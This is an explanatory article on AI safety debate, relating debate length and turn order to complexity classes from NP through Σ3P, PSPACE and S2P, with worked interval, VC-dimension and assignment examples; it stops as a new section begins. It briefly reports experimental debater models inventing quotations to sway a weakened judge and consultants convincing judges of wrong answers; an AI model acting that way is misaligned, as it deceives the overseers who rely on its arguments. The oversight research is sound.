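# Debate length and the polynomial hierarchy in AI safety debate

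## What a debate is, and how its length is counted

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train such systems. The winning debater gets the reward, and the hope is that telling the truth is the surest way to win.

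How much a debate can settle depends on how long it runs. A judge who sees only an answer has to take much of it on trust, but one who also sees an objection and a reply to it can decide questions well beyond their own ability. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, makes this exact for an idealised debate. The number of messages determines which class of questions the debate can settle, and adding messages moves it up a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. This result rests on strong assumptions, though, and a debate's length is easy to miscount, partly because writers on debate use the word "round" for several different things.

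### The game of 2018

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following a plain-language instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debates are part of training, and once training is over, the system can give its answer without debating.

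The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

In the paper's running example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice opens with Alaska, and Bob answers with Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, these two messages are enough, because Bob can beat any opening except the best destination, so Alice can only win by naming it. But the judge may not know all the relevant facts. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns. If the judge instead stopped the debate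 when the matter felt settled, the verdict would depend on when that happened.

The debaters leave out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including the beaches and the weather in February. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and switches to Hawaii, she loses. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between two strong players is evidence about that move, and a novice can count the score at the end. So the length that matters in a debate is the depth of a single line of argument, not the amount of material each side could have raised.

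### Replacing the judge with an algorithm

To get a theorem out of this, Irving and colleagues swap the person for an algorithm, and that takes some vocabulary.

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, and they measure how the work of answering a question grows with its size n, the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a question of size 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer can do easily. An exponential algorithm with 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰, far too many to be practical. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly in every case.

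NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts deciding a question efficiently with verifying a "yes" answer efficiently once somebody supplies a certificate. One of its examples is factoring, where the question is whether a number x has a divisor larger than 1 and no larger than y. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for answering this, but if someone supplies a divisor, a single long division confirms it. Most researchers believe that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it.

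The idealisation changes three things about the debate. The judge becomes a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads the question and the messages and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. H always applies its rule consistently and correctly. The debaters get unlimited computing power. Both also play optimally, meaning that whenever a winning message exists, the debater whose turn it is sends one. Alice now always defends "yes" and Bob always defends "no".

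The theorem in the 2018 paper also assumes that the theorist can choose the judge, H, to suit the problem. For each problem in the class, there is some judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. Human judges can't be tailored to the problem in this way, and Irving and colleagues leave to experiment whether people are good enough judges.

The idea of all-powerful provers arguing before a polynomial-time verifier is older than the AI safety proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and co-authors on alternating Turing machines, an abstract kind of computer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) rejects the assumption that provers are all-powerful as too strong, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that a winning strategy can exist without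 any training process ever finding it. Recent theory also tends to model human judgement as an oracle, which an algorithm can query but not inspect, whereas the 2018 paper models it as an algorithm.

### How moves become a formula

In the shortest possible debate, Alice sends one message x, and the judge computes H(q, x), where q is the question. Alice can win exactly when some message makes the judge output 1. Logicians write this as ∃x. H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". This is the definition of NP again, with the message as the proof and the judge as the checker.

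If Bob can reply with a message y, Alice needs a message x that wins whatever he says, so the formula becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Bob wins if, for every x Alice might send, he has some y that makes the judge output 0. These two statements are negations of each other, so for any question exactly one player has a winning strategy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites the same fact, De Morgan's law for quantifiers, as the reason such a game is well defined.

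The winner of a longer debate can be found by working backwards from the end. Once every message except the last is fixed, Alice wins if the last message is hers and at least one option makes H output 1, or if it is Bob's and all of his options do. This gives a winner for each position with one message left. The same rule then gives the winners one message earlier, with the winners already found serving as outcomes, and so on back to the empty transcript. Alice's turns therefore act as ∃ ("there exists") and Bob's as ∀ ("for all"), so under optimal play Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

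The order of the turns can decide who wins a game, even when the winning condition and the number of moves stay the same. Goldberg (2022), in the Oxford lecture slides *Computational Complexity; slides 9, HT 2022 PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, describes a Formula Game in which a player named ∃ and a player named ∀ take turns setting variables to true or false. Suppose there are two variables, and ∃ wins if exactly one of them ends up true. ∃ loses if she moves first, because ∀ can copy her choice, but she wins if she moves second, because she can pick the opposite of his.

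Irving and colleagues collect the cases in a table, which also pairs each length with a kind of machine learning. Its content is this:

| Messages | Formula | Class | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P = Σ0P | The judge answers alone; the counterpart is supervised learning, where a model imitates answers that people supply. |
| 1 | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP = Σ1P | Alice offers something the judge can check; the counterpart is reinforcement learning with a single agent. |
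| 2 | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ2P | Alice's message has to survive every reply Bob could make; the counterpart is a game of two moves. |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣnP | Points and counterpoints alternate n times, whatever the size of the question. |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | The permitted number of messages grows with the size of the question. |

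The 2018 paper's formula for n steps ends in ∃, which is right only when n is odd, because Bob speaks last when n is even. The paper's abstract also pairs "direct judging" with NP, while the top row of the table has P. The abstract fits the second row, where a judge checks an answer that an AI system has produced, rather than the top row, where the judge gets no help.

The polynomial hierarchy (PH) is the union of all the levels with a fixed number of messages, where "fixed" means chosen once for the whole problem, before anyone sees a particular question. A debate format with six messages for every question is at level six, however large the questions get. A format in which the number of messages grows with the size of the question, such as 100 messages for size 100 and 1,000 for size 1,000, has no level. It belongs in the last row, with PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can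 decide using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy, and the last row is a theorem with its own proof.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". They do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and in their conclusion they list an error-free judge and all-powerful agents among the assumptions a richer theory should drop. They use the table only to argue that, in principle, the bottleneck can be the strength of the models and the ability to train them rather than the judge's feedback.

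### Messages, alternations and rounds

The textbook definition supplies most of the rules for counting. In Arora and Barak (2007), *Computational Complexity*, a problem belongs to ΣkP if there is a polynomial-time machine M and a polynomial bound on length such that the answer is "yes" exactly when

∃u₁ ∀u₂ ∃u₃ … M(q, u₁, …, uₖ) = 1,

with k quantifiers that take turns and every uᵢ within the bound. Read M as the judge and each u as a message, and this is a debate.

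Message length is bounded because the judge has to read what the debaters write in time polynomial in the size of the question. Within that limit, a one-line objection and a fifty-page objection each count as one message.

If Alice speaks twice in a row, her two messages also count as one. "There exists x, and there exists x′" means the same as "there exists a pair (x, x′)", so neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge. Lecture notes from the University of Washington build this into the definition, which uses k groups of alternating quantifiers. The number of alternations, or changes of speaker, therefore determines the level, and k merged messages have k − 1 alternations. Arora and Barak give an equivalent definition using alternating Turing machines, whose states are labelled ∃ or ∀. A machine for level k may switch labels at most k − 1 times.

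A message that the judge ignores also drops out of the formula, and the messages on either side of it merge. This matters when reading Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who have the debaters alternate one bit at a time and call 2k such bits a debate of length k. If Alice wants to send a thousand bits and Bob a ten-bit reply, each needs roughly a thousand turns in this format, and nearly all of Bob's are filler. The debate still counts as only two messages in the hierarchy, because the filler is ignored.

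A debate with k messages corresponds to the class ΣkP if Alice speaks first and ΠkP if Bob does, because the formula then starts with ∀. When Bob sends the only message, the class is coNP. He looks for a refutation, and the answer is "yes" if none exists. For example, if the factoring question is changed to ask whether x has no divisor up to y, Bob wins by naming such a divisor, if there is one. In general, ΠkP contains the questions in ΣkP with "yes" and "no" swapped. Changing who speaks first moves a problem by at most one level, because Alice can always open with a message that the judge ignores, which turns k messages opened by Bob into k + 1 opened by Alice.

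In Lechner and colleagues' setup, the first speaker also chooses which answer to defend. She must be able to win by defending the correct answer, whether it is yes or no. This stricter requirement puts the problem in both ΣkP and ΠkP.

Papers use the word "round" in different ways. Irving and colleagues call the Alaska–Bali exchange a two-round debate, so a round there is one message. A few paragraphs later, they use "a single round of the debate game" to mean an entire debate. For Lechner and colleagues, a debate of length n has 2n messages, n from each side. A numbered round of their learning process is a complete debate about a new question. In experiments, a round usually consists of one message from each debater.

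Three rounds in the experimental sense contain six messages and five alternations if Alice speaks first in each round and Bob reads her message before he replies. The formula's quantifiers are ∃∀∃∀∃∀, so the level is Σ6P, not the Σ3P that "three rounds" might suggest.

If the debaters write simultaneously, the judge still sees six statements after three rounds, but the debate no longer counts as length six. Bob has not read Alice's statement from the same round, so he cannot choose his own in response to it, and the pattern "for every x there is a y" no longer applies. Irving and colleagues mention this variant as a way to remove any advantage from going first, though it replaces optimal play with Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The natural way to measure this format is to count simultaneous exchanges, of which there are three here. Even a single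 exchange corresponds to a separate complexity class, S2P.

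## One, two and three messages: an answer, a critique and a rebuttal

In a three-message debate, Alice gives an answer, Bob criticises it, and Alice replies to the criticism. The two shorter formats stop after the first or second message. One small example from learning theory illustrates all three lengths.

Take some points on a number line and label each of them + or −. A rule is an interval, endpoints included, and it labels the points inside it + and the points outside it −. The family of rules is the set of all intervals. Three points have eight possible labellings, and intervals produce seven of them:

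| Labelling of the points 1, 3, 5 | An interval that produces it |
|---|---|
| + + + | 1 to 5 |
| + + − | 1 to 3 |
| + − − | 0 to 2 |
| − + + | 3 to 5 |
| − + − | 2 to 4 |
| − − + | 4 to 6 |
| − − − | 6 to 7 |
| + − + | none |

The last row has no interval because any interval that contains 1 and 5 also contains 3. Learning theorists care about such missing labellings. A program that learns from labelled examples searches a family of rules for one that fits them, and the more labellings the family can produce, the weaker the evidence a good fit provides for the rule.

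### One message: a rule that fits

The question supplies the points and a labelling, and Alice claims that some rule produces this labelling. If the labelling is − + +, she sends "3 to 5". The judge works out which label this interval gives each point, compares the results with the labelling in the question, and declares her the winner. As a formula, the claim is

∃ rule. H(points, labelling, rule),

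with a single quantifier, so it belongs to NP. Alice may have searched through a vast number of rules, but the judge only tests the one she names. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person who couldn't control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip can still see whether the robot managed one.

If the labelling is + − +, Alice loses whatever she sends. The judge's "no" is correct, because under optimal play she would have named a fitting rule if one existed. But the judge has only seen one interval fail, which is hardly evidence about the others, so the "no" rests on the assumption that Alice wanted to win and overlooked nothing.

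Suppose a lone debater instead claims that no rule in the family produces this labelling. He can list rules that fail, and the judge can confirm each failure, but this proves the claim only if the family is small enough to list in full. For intervals, the remark about 1, 3 and 5 is already a complete proof, but no such short proof is known for families in general. These are coNP claims, and if all coNP claims had short checkable proofs, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

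### Why consultancy stays in NP

Experiments on debate often include a baseline with a single debater, called consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which one AI model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, which is correct half the time. The judge asks the model probing questions for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also includes a shorter version called "Propaganda", in which the model makes one statement and the judge decides without asking anything.

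Questions look like a large improvement on a single statement. In the idealised model they add nothing, provided the judge is deterministic.

A longer monologue adds nothing either, since messages that one debater sends in a row count as one. Letting a deterministic judge ask questions also adds nothing, because a consultant with unlimited computing power can predict them. The judge's first question depends only on the question under debate, and each later one depends only on the conversation so far. The consultant can therefore work out the first question, choose an answer, work out the second question, and so on, then send all its answers at the start. The judge replays the conversation, computing each question and looking up the reply, and reaches the same verdict as in the live exchange. The replay takes polynomial time because the live exchange did. The whole conversation can therefore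 be replaced by one message that a polynomial-time judge can check, so the problem is in NP.

In the interval example, the judge might ask a consultant what its rule does at 1, then 3, then 5, and the consultant might reply "+", "−" and "+". Each reply on its own fits some interval. The judge only catches the fraud by making the consultant name a rule and testing it at all three points, which doesn't require a conversation. Questions can save a person a lot of reading and make a proof easier to follow, but the result concerns only which claims the consultant can prove.

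Random questions change this because a consultant can't prepare for questions it can't foresee. With enough of them, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE while rarely getting a false one through. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to an organiser reviewing a conference schedule. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and violates at least one, checking a requirement picked uniformly at random exposes a violation with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies. If the organiser always checks the same few requirements, the model can put the violation in one that isn't checked. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, so a request for clarification doesn't count.

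The PSPACE result for a single prover has a limitation that matters for AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that it fails when the computation under review consults a black box, such as a person's judgement, while the corresponding result for debate still holds.

The NP reading also assumes that the judge accepts only what it has checked. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges, and in a variant where the consultant chose its own answer, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. These judges were accepting arguments they couldn't verify, and with no opponent to object, a wrong answer could convince them just by sounding as good as a right one.

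### Two messages: a critic who wants to find the flaw

Now the question supplies only the points, and Alice claims that at least one labelling of them is beyond every rule in the family. She sends a labelling. Bob replies with a rule, and he wins if his rule produces her labelling. The formula is

∃ labelling ∀ rule. H(points, labelling, rule),

where H outputs 1 if the rule gets at least one point wrong. This is the Σ2P pattern.

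With the points 1, 3 and 5, Alice's claim is true, and she wins by sending + − +. If Bob tries "1 to 5", point 3 gets a + where Alice has a −, and every other interval fails too. With only the points 1 and 3, her claim is false, and she loses with any of the four possible labellings. Bob answers + + with "1 to 3", + − with "0 to 2", − + with "2 to 4" and − − with "6 to 7".

When Alice wins, the judge has again seen a single rule fail. But this time Bob picked the rule, and he would have won if he had picked one that worked. A lone defender of the same claim would have an incentive to show the judge only the rules that fail.

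Many practical questions have this form. *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002) lists more than 80 problems from the second level of the hierarchy and above. One of them asks whether a logical formula of a certain type has an equivalent of at most a given size. Alice writes out the shorter formula, and Bob looks for an input on which the two formulas give different outputs. Similarly, one programmer might simplify a piece of code while another looks for a test case that breaks it.

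Another entry, from game theory, shows when a critic is needed. Each player in a game chooses an action, and tables list the payoffs. If there are 30 players with two actions each, Alice can propose an action for everyone, and the judge can check whether any of the 30 players would gain by switching alone. Whether a Nash equilibrium exists is therefore a one-message question. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can switch together and all end up better off. Thirty players form more than a billion groups, far too many for the judge to try, but Bob only has to name one group and its joint switch, and the judge can compare the payoffs before and after. Whether a strong equilibrium exists is a Σ2P question. The judge can recognise a flaw in both cases, but needs Bob in the second because there are too many possible flaws to check.

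### Three messages: a reply to the critic

For the third game, the question supplies only a number k. Alice claims that there are k points for which the family can produce every labelling. She names the points, Bob chooses a labelling of them, and she has to answer with a rule that produces it:

∃ points ∀ labelling ∃ rule. H(points, labelling, rule).

Let k be 3. Alice opens with 1, 3 and 5, and Bob replies + − +. Alice loses because no interval includes 1 and 5 but leaves out 3. Bob can win against any three points by labeling the outer two + and the middle one −, so the claim is false for k = 3.

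It is true for k = 2. Alice can open with 1 and 3, and she can then answer each of the four replies that beat her in the two-message game. For example, if Bob sends + −, she answers "0 to 2".

In learning theory, a family shatters a set of points if it produces every labelling of that set. The family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of its richness, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The three-message game therefore decides whether the VC dimension is at least k. Intervals, for example, have VC dimension 2.

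In all three games, the judge checks whether a rule fits a given labelling of some points. In the one-message game, the question fixes the points and the labelling, and Alice chooses only the rule. In the two-message game, Alice chooses the labelling and Bob chooses the rule. In the three-message game, the players also choose the points. The judge's work therefore barely grows with the number of messages, while the number of possible games grows enormously.

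### When the rules are too many to list

Intervals are too simple to need a debate. Some interval fits a labelling unless a − lies between two +s. Any three different points have a labelling that no interval produces, and the VC dimension of intervals is 2. An algorithm can settle all three claims in polynomial time. For richer families, the difficulty depends on how the question describes the rules.

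Suppose the question lists the whole family in a table, with a row for each rule and a column for each point. To shatter k points, a family needs at least 2ᵏ different rules, one for each labelling. A family of 1,000 rules can therefore shatter at most nine points, since ten would take 1,024. The game then needs only one message instead of three, because the judge can check Alice's answer without Bob. Alice names her points, and the judge looks in the table for each of their labellings, of which there are at most 512.

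An algorithm without any help takes longer, but it can still solve the problem by trying every set of points up to the maximum size. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) puts the running time of this search at n to a power proportional to log n, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (2025) cites a result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that the listed version is among the hardest problems in LogNP, a class between P and NP.

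The judge's task is harder when the question describes the family with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The circuit takes two inputs, the number i of a rule and a point x, and outputs 1 if rule i labels x with a +. If i and x are each 100 bits long, a circuit with a few thousand gates can describe about 10³⁰ rules. The size of the question is now the size of the circuit, so the judge can no longer check every rule, and may not be able to check every labelling either.

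The three-message debate still works. *Problem Set 3* (2023), from a complexity course at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, asks students to prove this. Rule numbers of n bits allow at most 2ⁿ rules, so the family can't shatter more than n points. If each point takes n bits, Alice's opening takes at most n² bits, Bob's labelling at most n, and Alice's final rule number n, all within the polynomial limit on messages. The judge runs the circuit once for each point and compares the output with Bob's label, so the problem is in Σ3P.

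Marcus Schaefer proved that the VC dimension problem is also as hard as any problem in Σ3P. The catalogue by Schaefer and Umans lists it as Σ3P-complete, which means that it belongs to the class and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other problem in the class into it without changing the answer. So if someone found a two-message debate for VC dimension, the translation would yield a two-message debate for every question that three messages can settle. Nobody has ruled this out, though few complexity theorists expect it.

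The translation uses the choice of points to imitate any opening message. In an arbitrary three-message game, Alice sends p, Bob sends q and Alice sends r, each n bits long. A hint from TIFR outlines the translation, and the details are as follows.

1. For every possible opening p, create a block of n points, one for each bit of a reply.
2. For every triple of messages p, q and r, create one rule. If Alice wins the original game with these messages, the rule puts a + on those points of block p where q has a 1. Otherwise it puts a − on every point.
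3. Ask whether the family shatters some set of n points.

Shattering block p requires a fitting rule for each labelling q, and such a rule exists when some r wins the original game. So the family shatters the block exactly when p is a winning opening. Alice can't win by mixing points from several blocks, because Bob would then label all of them +, and no rule has +s in more than one block. The labelling with no +s needs separate handling, because losing triples also produce it. Adding a bit to q and letting Alice win automatically whenever that bit is 0 fixes this. Since the original judge runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-size circuit can compute all these rules.

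Mossel and Umans proved in *On the Complexity of Approximating the VC Dimension* that even estimating the VC dimension of a family described by a circuit to within any factor smaller than 2 is at least as hard as every problem in Σ3P. A single prover who answers random questions is enough for an estimate within a factor of exactly 2.

The opponent becomes dispensable there because the judge can use random choices instead. Alice names k points, and the judge picks a labelling by tossing coins rather than asking Bob. If the true dimension is less than k/2, a counting result called Sauer's lemma implies that the family misses at least half of the labellings, so a random one defeats Alice at least half the time. Repeating the test makes her chance of surviving as small as the judge likes. With intervals and ten points, the family produces only 56 of the 1,024 labellings, so a single random choice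 catches a false claim about 95% of the time.

With three points, though, only one labelling in eight defeats her. When the claim is about a hundred points and is barely false, as few as one labelling in 10³⁰ may defeat her. Coin tosses would almost never find that labelling, but Bob finds it every time if he plays optimally.

### The judge has to check the last message alone

The judge in the interval games can always test a rule, but human judges often can't test what they hear. The 2018 paper's holiday debate, in which Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali, shows how this affects the number of messages a debate needs.

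Suppose Bali is the better choice if the traveller can get there. The judge likes warm weather, has forgotten about the passport and hasn't heard of expedited service. They know the departure date, and can confirm how long expedited service takes once Bob mentions it. The table shows whom the judge would favour if the debate had a fixed limit.

| Last message allowed | Departure in six weeks (Bali is right) | Departure in ten days (Alaska is right) |
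|---|---|---|
| 2: "Bali" | Bali, correct | Bali, wrong |
| 3: the passport won't arrive | Alaska, wrong | Alaska, correct |
| 4: expedited service takes two weeks | Bali, correct | Alaska, correct |

Only the four-message debate produces the right verdict in both cases. With six weeks to go, the third message makes the verdict worse, because it misleads the judge and Bob cannot reply. The 2018 theorem avoids this by tailoring the judge to the problem.

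The last message is only useful if the judge can check it unaided, because nobody can answer it. If the judge believes a message without being able to check it, the last debater can win by making something up. For example, a judge who took Alice's word that her interval fits would let her win the three-message game whether k is 3 or 300. If the judge disregards the message, the debate is effectively one message shorter. The formula has the same requirement. Once the players have filled in every quantifier, only H remains, and it has to run in polynomial time with no further help.

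Earlier messages don't have to meet this standard. The judge may be unable to check Alice's claim that the family shatters her points, but that is acceptable because Bob can respond.

This also means that a rebuttal is useful when the judge can't check the criticism alone. In the two-message game, Bob criticises Alice's labelling by naming a rule that supposedly produces it. If he is lying, the judge finds out by testing the rule, so Alice has nothing useful to add. In the three-message game, Bob criticises by giving a labelling himself. If Alice has named 1 and 3 and he replies + −, he is in effect claiming that no rule labels them this way. That claim is false, but when a circuit describes the family, the judge can't search all the rules to find out. Alice can show that it is false by naming one rule that fits, which the judge can test.

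A rebuttal matters when a critique can be false without the judge noticing and Alice has a short reply that the judge can check. If the judge could also miss an error in her reply, Bob needs a fourth message. Irving and colleagues describe the same progression in everyday terms. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, the critique alleging that flaw may itself be flawed, and so on.

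Whether a judge can see through a critique depends on the judge as well as on the critique. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) call the three formats A, AB and ABA. They found that a rebuttal helped only after they had weakened the judge. The critic routinely invented quotations when arguing before this weakened judge, which could have checked them against the full solution it had in view but was still easily swayed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that rebuttals added little to verdicts once the judge had read the first critique.

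## Debates in which both sides speak at the same time

In many experiments, Alice and Bob write their statements for each round without seeing each other's. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also bases its theory on this format. Both debaters send a message in every round, based only on earlier rounds. Turn-taking is the special case in which they take turns sending empty messages.

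Speaking at the same time puts the critic at a disadvantage in the two-message interval game. With only the points 1 and 3, Alice's claim that some labelling can't be produced by any interval is false, but Bob has to read her labelling to know which interval refutes it. If they write at the same time, he has to guess. Any interval he names refutes only one of her four possible labellings, so Alice will often win with a false claim. With the points 1, 3 and 5, her claim is true, and she still wins with + − + whichever interval Bob names.

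### A message that beats every reply

A simultaneous exchange gives the right verdict reliably if the honest side has a message that wins whatever the other side sends. Ran Canetti defined the class of problems with this property, S2P, in the mid-1990s, and so, independently, did Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*. A problem belongs to S2P if some polynomial-time judge H meets two conditions:

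- if the answer is "yes", then ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1, so Alice has a message that beats everything Bob could send;
- if the answer is "no", then ∃y ∀x. H(q, x, y) = 0, so Bob has a message that beats everything Alice could send.

The condition for "yes" is the same as in Σ2P, where Bob replies after reading Alice's message. The condition for "no" is stricter because a single y must work against every x, whereas in Σ2P Bob can choose a different y for each x.

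The Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) describes the game as an enormous table with a row for each message Alice could send and a column for each message Bob could send. A cell contains 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. When the answer is "yes", some row is all ones, and when it is "no", some column is all zeros. A table can't have both, because the cell where the row and column meet would have to contain both 1 and 0.

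When both sides speak at the same time, neither may have a choice that wins whatever the other does. In the two-variable formula game described earlier, whoever moves second wins, so if both players move together, either can lose with either choice. S2P requires one side to have a choice that always wins, so a judge like this one doesn't satisfy the definition, although a different judge might still work for the same problem.

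Canetti's definition instead requires both debaters to have a message that guarantees the correct verdict, but *S2p ⊆ ZPPNP* (Cai, 2001) shows that it gives the same class. Each debater adds one bit stating which answer they defend. If they agree, the judge accepts that answer. Otherwise, the judge runs the original game with the "yes" side in Alice's role.

### The largest satisfying assignment

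Take three variables, a, b and c, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the formula

(a or c) and (not a or not b) and (not a or not c).

Of the eight possible assignments, only 001, 011 and 100 make the formula true. Read as binary numbers, they are 1, 3 and 4. The question is whether the largest satisfying assignment ends in 1. The largest is 100, which ends in 0, so the answer is "no" and Bob is the honest side.

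Alice and Bob each submit an assignment. The judge discards any that doesn't satisfy the formula, keeps the larger of those that remain, and reads its last bit. Alice wins if it is 1 and Bob wins if it is 0. Bob also wins if neither assignment is valid. These are the verdicts:

| Alice sends | Bob: 001 | Bob: 011 | Bob: 100 | Bob: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
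| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| invalid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The column for 100 is all zeros, so Bob wins by sending it, whatever Alice sends. Removing the last part of the formula, "(not a or not c)", makes 101 a satisfying assignment too, and the largest one. Alice then wins by sending 101, because Bob has no larger valid assignment to send.

By itself, Bob's message shows that the assignment 100 satisfies the formula, but not that every larger assignment fails. The judge could check all eight assignments here, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. When Alice also submits an assignment, the judge only needs to test hers and Bob's, because she would have submitted the largest satisfying assignment if it had ended in 1.

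### Why this reaches P with an NP oracle

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm can ask an oracle NP questions and get correct answers immediately. It can then find the largest satisfying assignment one bit at a time. For the original formula, it asks whether any satisfying assignment starts with 1 (yes), then 11 (no), then 101 (no), which leaves 100. Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve.

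The same kind of debate can settle every problem in Pᴺᴾ. Each debater writes down the oracle's answers in order, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and attaches a short proof to each 1 but not to the 0s. The judge reruns the algorithm with each debater's answers, discards any submission with a faulty proof, and keeps the larger string of answers. The verdict is the algorithm's output for that string.

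The true string always wins. At the first place where it differs from another valid string, the algorithm has received the same answers up to that point, so both strings are answering the same question. The false string can't have a 1 there if the truth is 0, because no proof exists for that 1. It must have a 0 where the truth is 1, which makes it smaller.

Russell and Sundaram prove the stronger result that one exchange is still enough when the algorithm's questions are themselves S2P problems, each needing its own debate. Debaters attach to each answer the message they would send in a debate about that question. The judge finds the first answer on which the two sides disagree and runs that one debate with the attached messages. Russell and Sundaram also show that S2P contains MA, the class of problems for which a judge who tosses coins can check a single message from Alice.

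In the assignment game, the judge ranks all valid messages in a single order, and the best one wins. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2026) describes the class L2P, in which the judge's preferences must always form such a ranking. L2P contains Pᴺᴾ and lies inside S2P. A judge in S2P may have circular preferences among the weaker messages, as long as the honest side has a message that no other message beats. Whether this makes S2P larger than L2P is an open question.

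### Why a critic who has read the answer can do more

Cai proved that one simultaneous exchange can't decide much more than Pᴺᴾ. Every problem in S2P is in ZPP with an NP oracle, the class of problems solved by polynomial-time randomized algorithms that can query the oracle. These algorithms never return a wrong answer, but they occasionally return no answer.

Cai's algorithm keeps a list of Alice's possible messages, starting with an arbitrary one, and repeats these steps:

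1. Ask the oracle whether Bob has a message that beats everything on the list. If he has none, the answer is "yes", because an unbeatable message of Bob's would have beaten the whole list.
2. If only a few of Bob's messages beat the list, find them all and test whether any is unbeatable. The answer is "no" if one is, and "yes" otherwise.
3. If many beat the list, take a random sample of them and look for a message of Alice's that beats the entire sample. If none exists, the answer is "no". Otherwise, add her message to the list and start again.

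A message that beats the whole sample very probably also beats at least half of Bob's remaining candidates. If messages have 128 bits, 114 halvings reduce the number of candidates from 2¹²⁸ to at most 16,384, few enough to test one by one.

The algorithm can finish without finding the winning message. In *Search versus Decision for S2P*, Fortnow (2025) shows that finding an unbeatable message is probably harder than deciding which side has one. If being able to decide always gave a way to find the message, every problem in both Σ2P and Π2P would be in ZPP with an NP oracle, which he considers unlikely. Playing optimally can therefore be harder for the honest debater than answering the question. According to *Computational Complexity*, this gap disappears when the judge ranks all the messages. In the assignment game, for instance, the method that answers the question also finds the winning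 assignment.

According to the same post, S2P and Pᴺᴾ are equal under standard assumptions about replacing coin tosses with deterministic computation. The assignment game would then be typical of everything that debaters can settle in one simultaneous exchange.

Most complexity theorists believe that S2P, where both sides speak at the same time, is smaller than Σ2P, where Bob reads Alice's message first. S2P is symmetric between the two sides and lies inside both Σ2P and Π2P. If it contained all of Σ2P, it would also contain all of Π2P, so Σ2P and Π2P would be equal and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Computational Complexity reports that Harry Buhrman and Lance Fortnow constructed an oracle relative to which S2P is smaller than the intersection of Σ2P and Π2P. So no proof that S2P equals this intersection can work for every oracle. But they built the oracle for this purpose,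 and it needn't resemble human judgement.

Cai credits Samik Sengupta with showing that one simultaneous exchange could settle every question in the polynomial hierarchy if NP problems had polynomial-size circuits. Suppose Bob's message picks a formula and Alice has to produce an assignment that satisfies it without seeing his choice. She could send a circuit that finds a satisfying assignment for any formula he might pick, and the judge could run it on the one he did. Few complexity theorists expect circuits this small to exist for NP problems.

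### Several simultaneous exchanges

Now suppose there are k exchanges, and both sides read each other's messages after each one. Assume also that one side always has a winning strategy without random choices. Two short arguments then place this format in the polynomial hierarchy.

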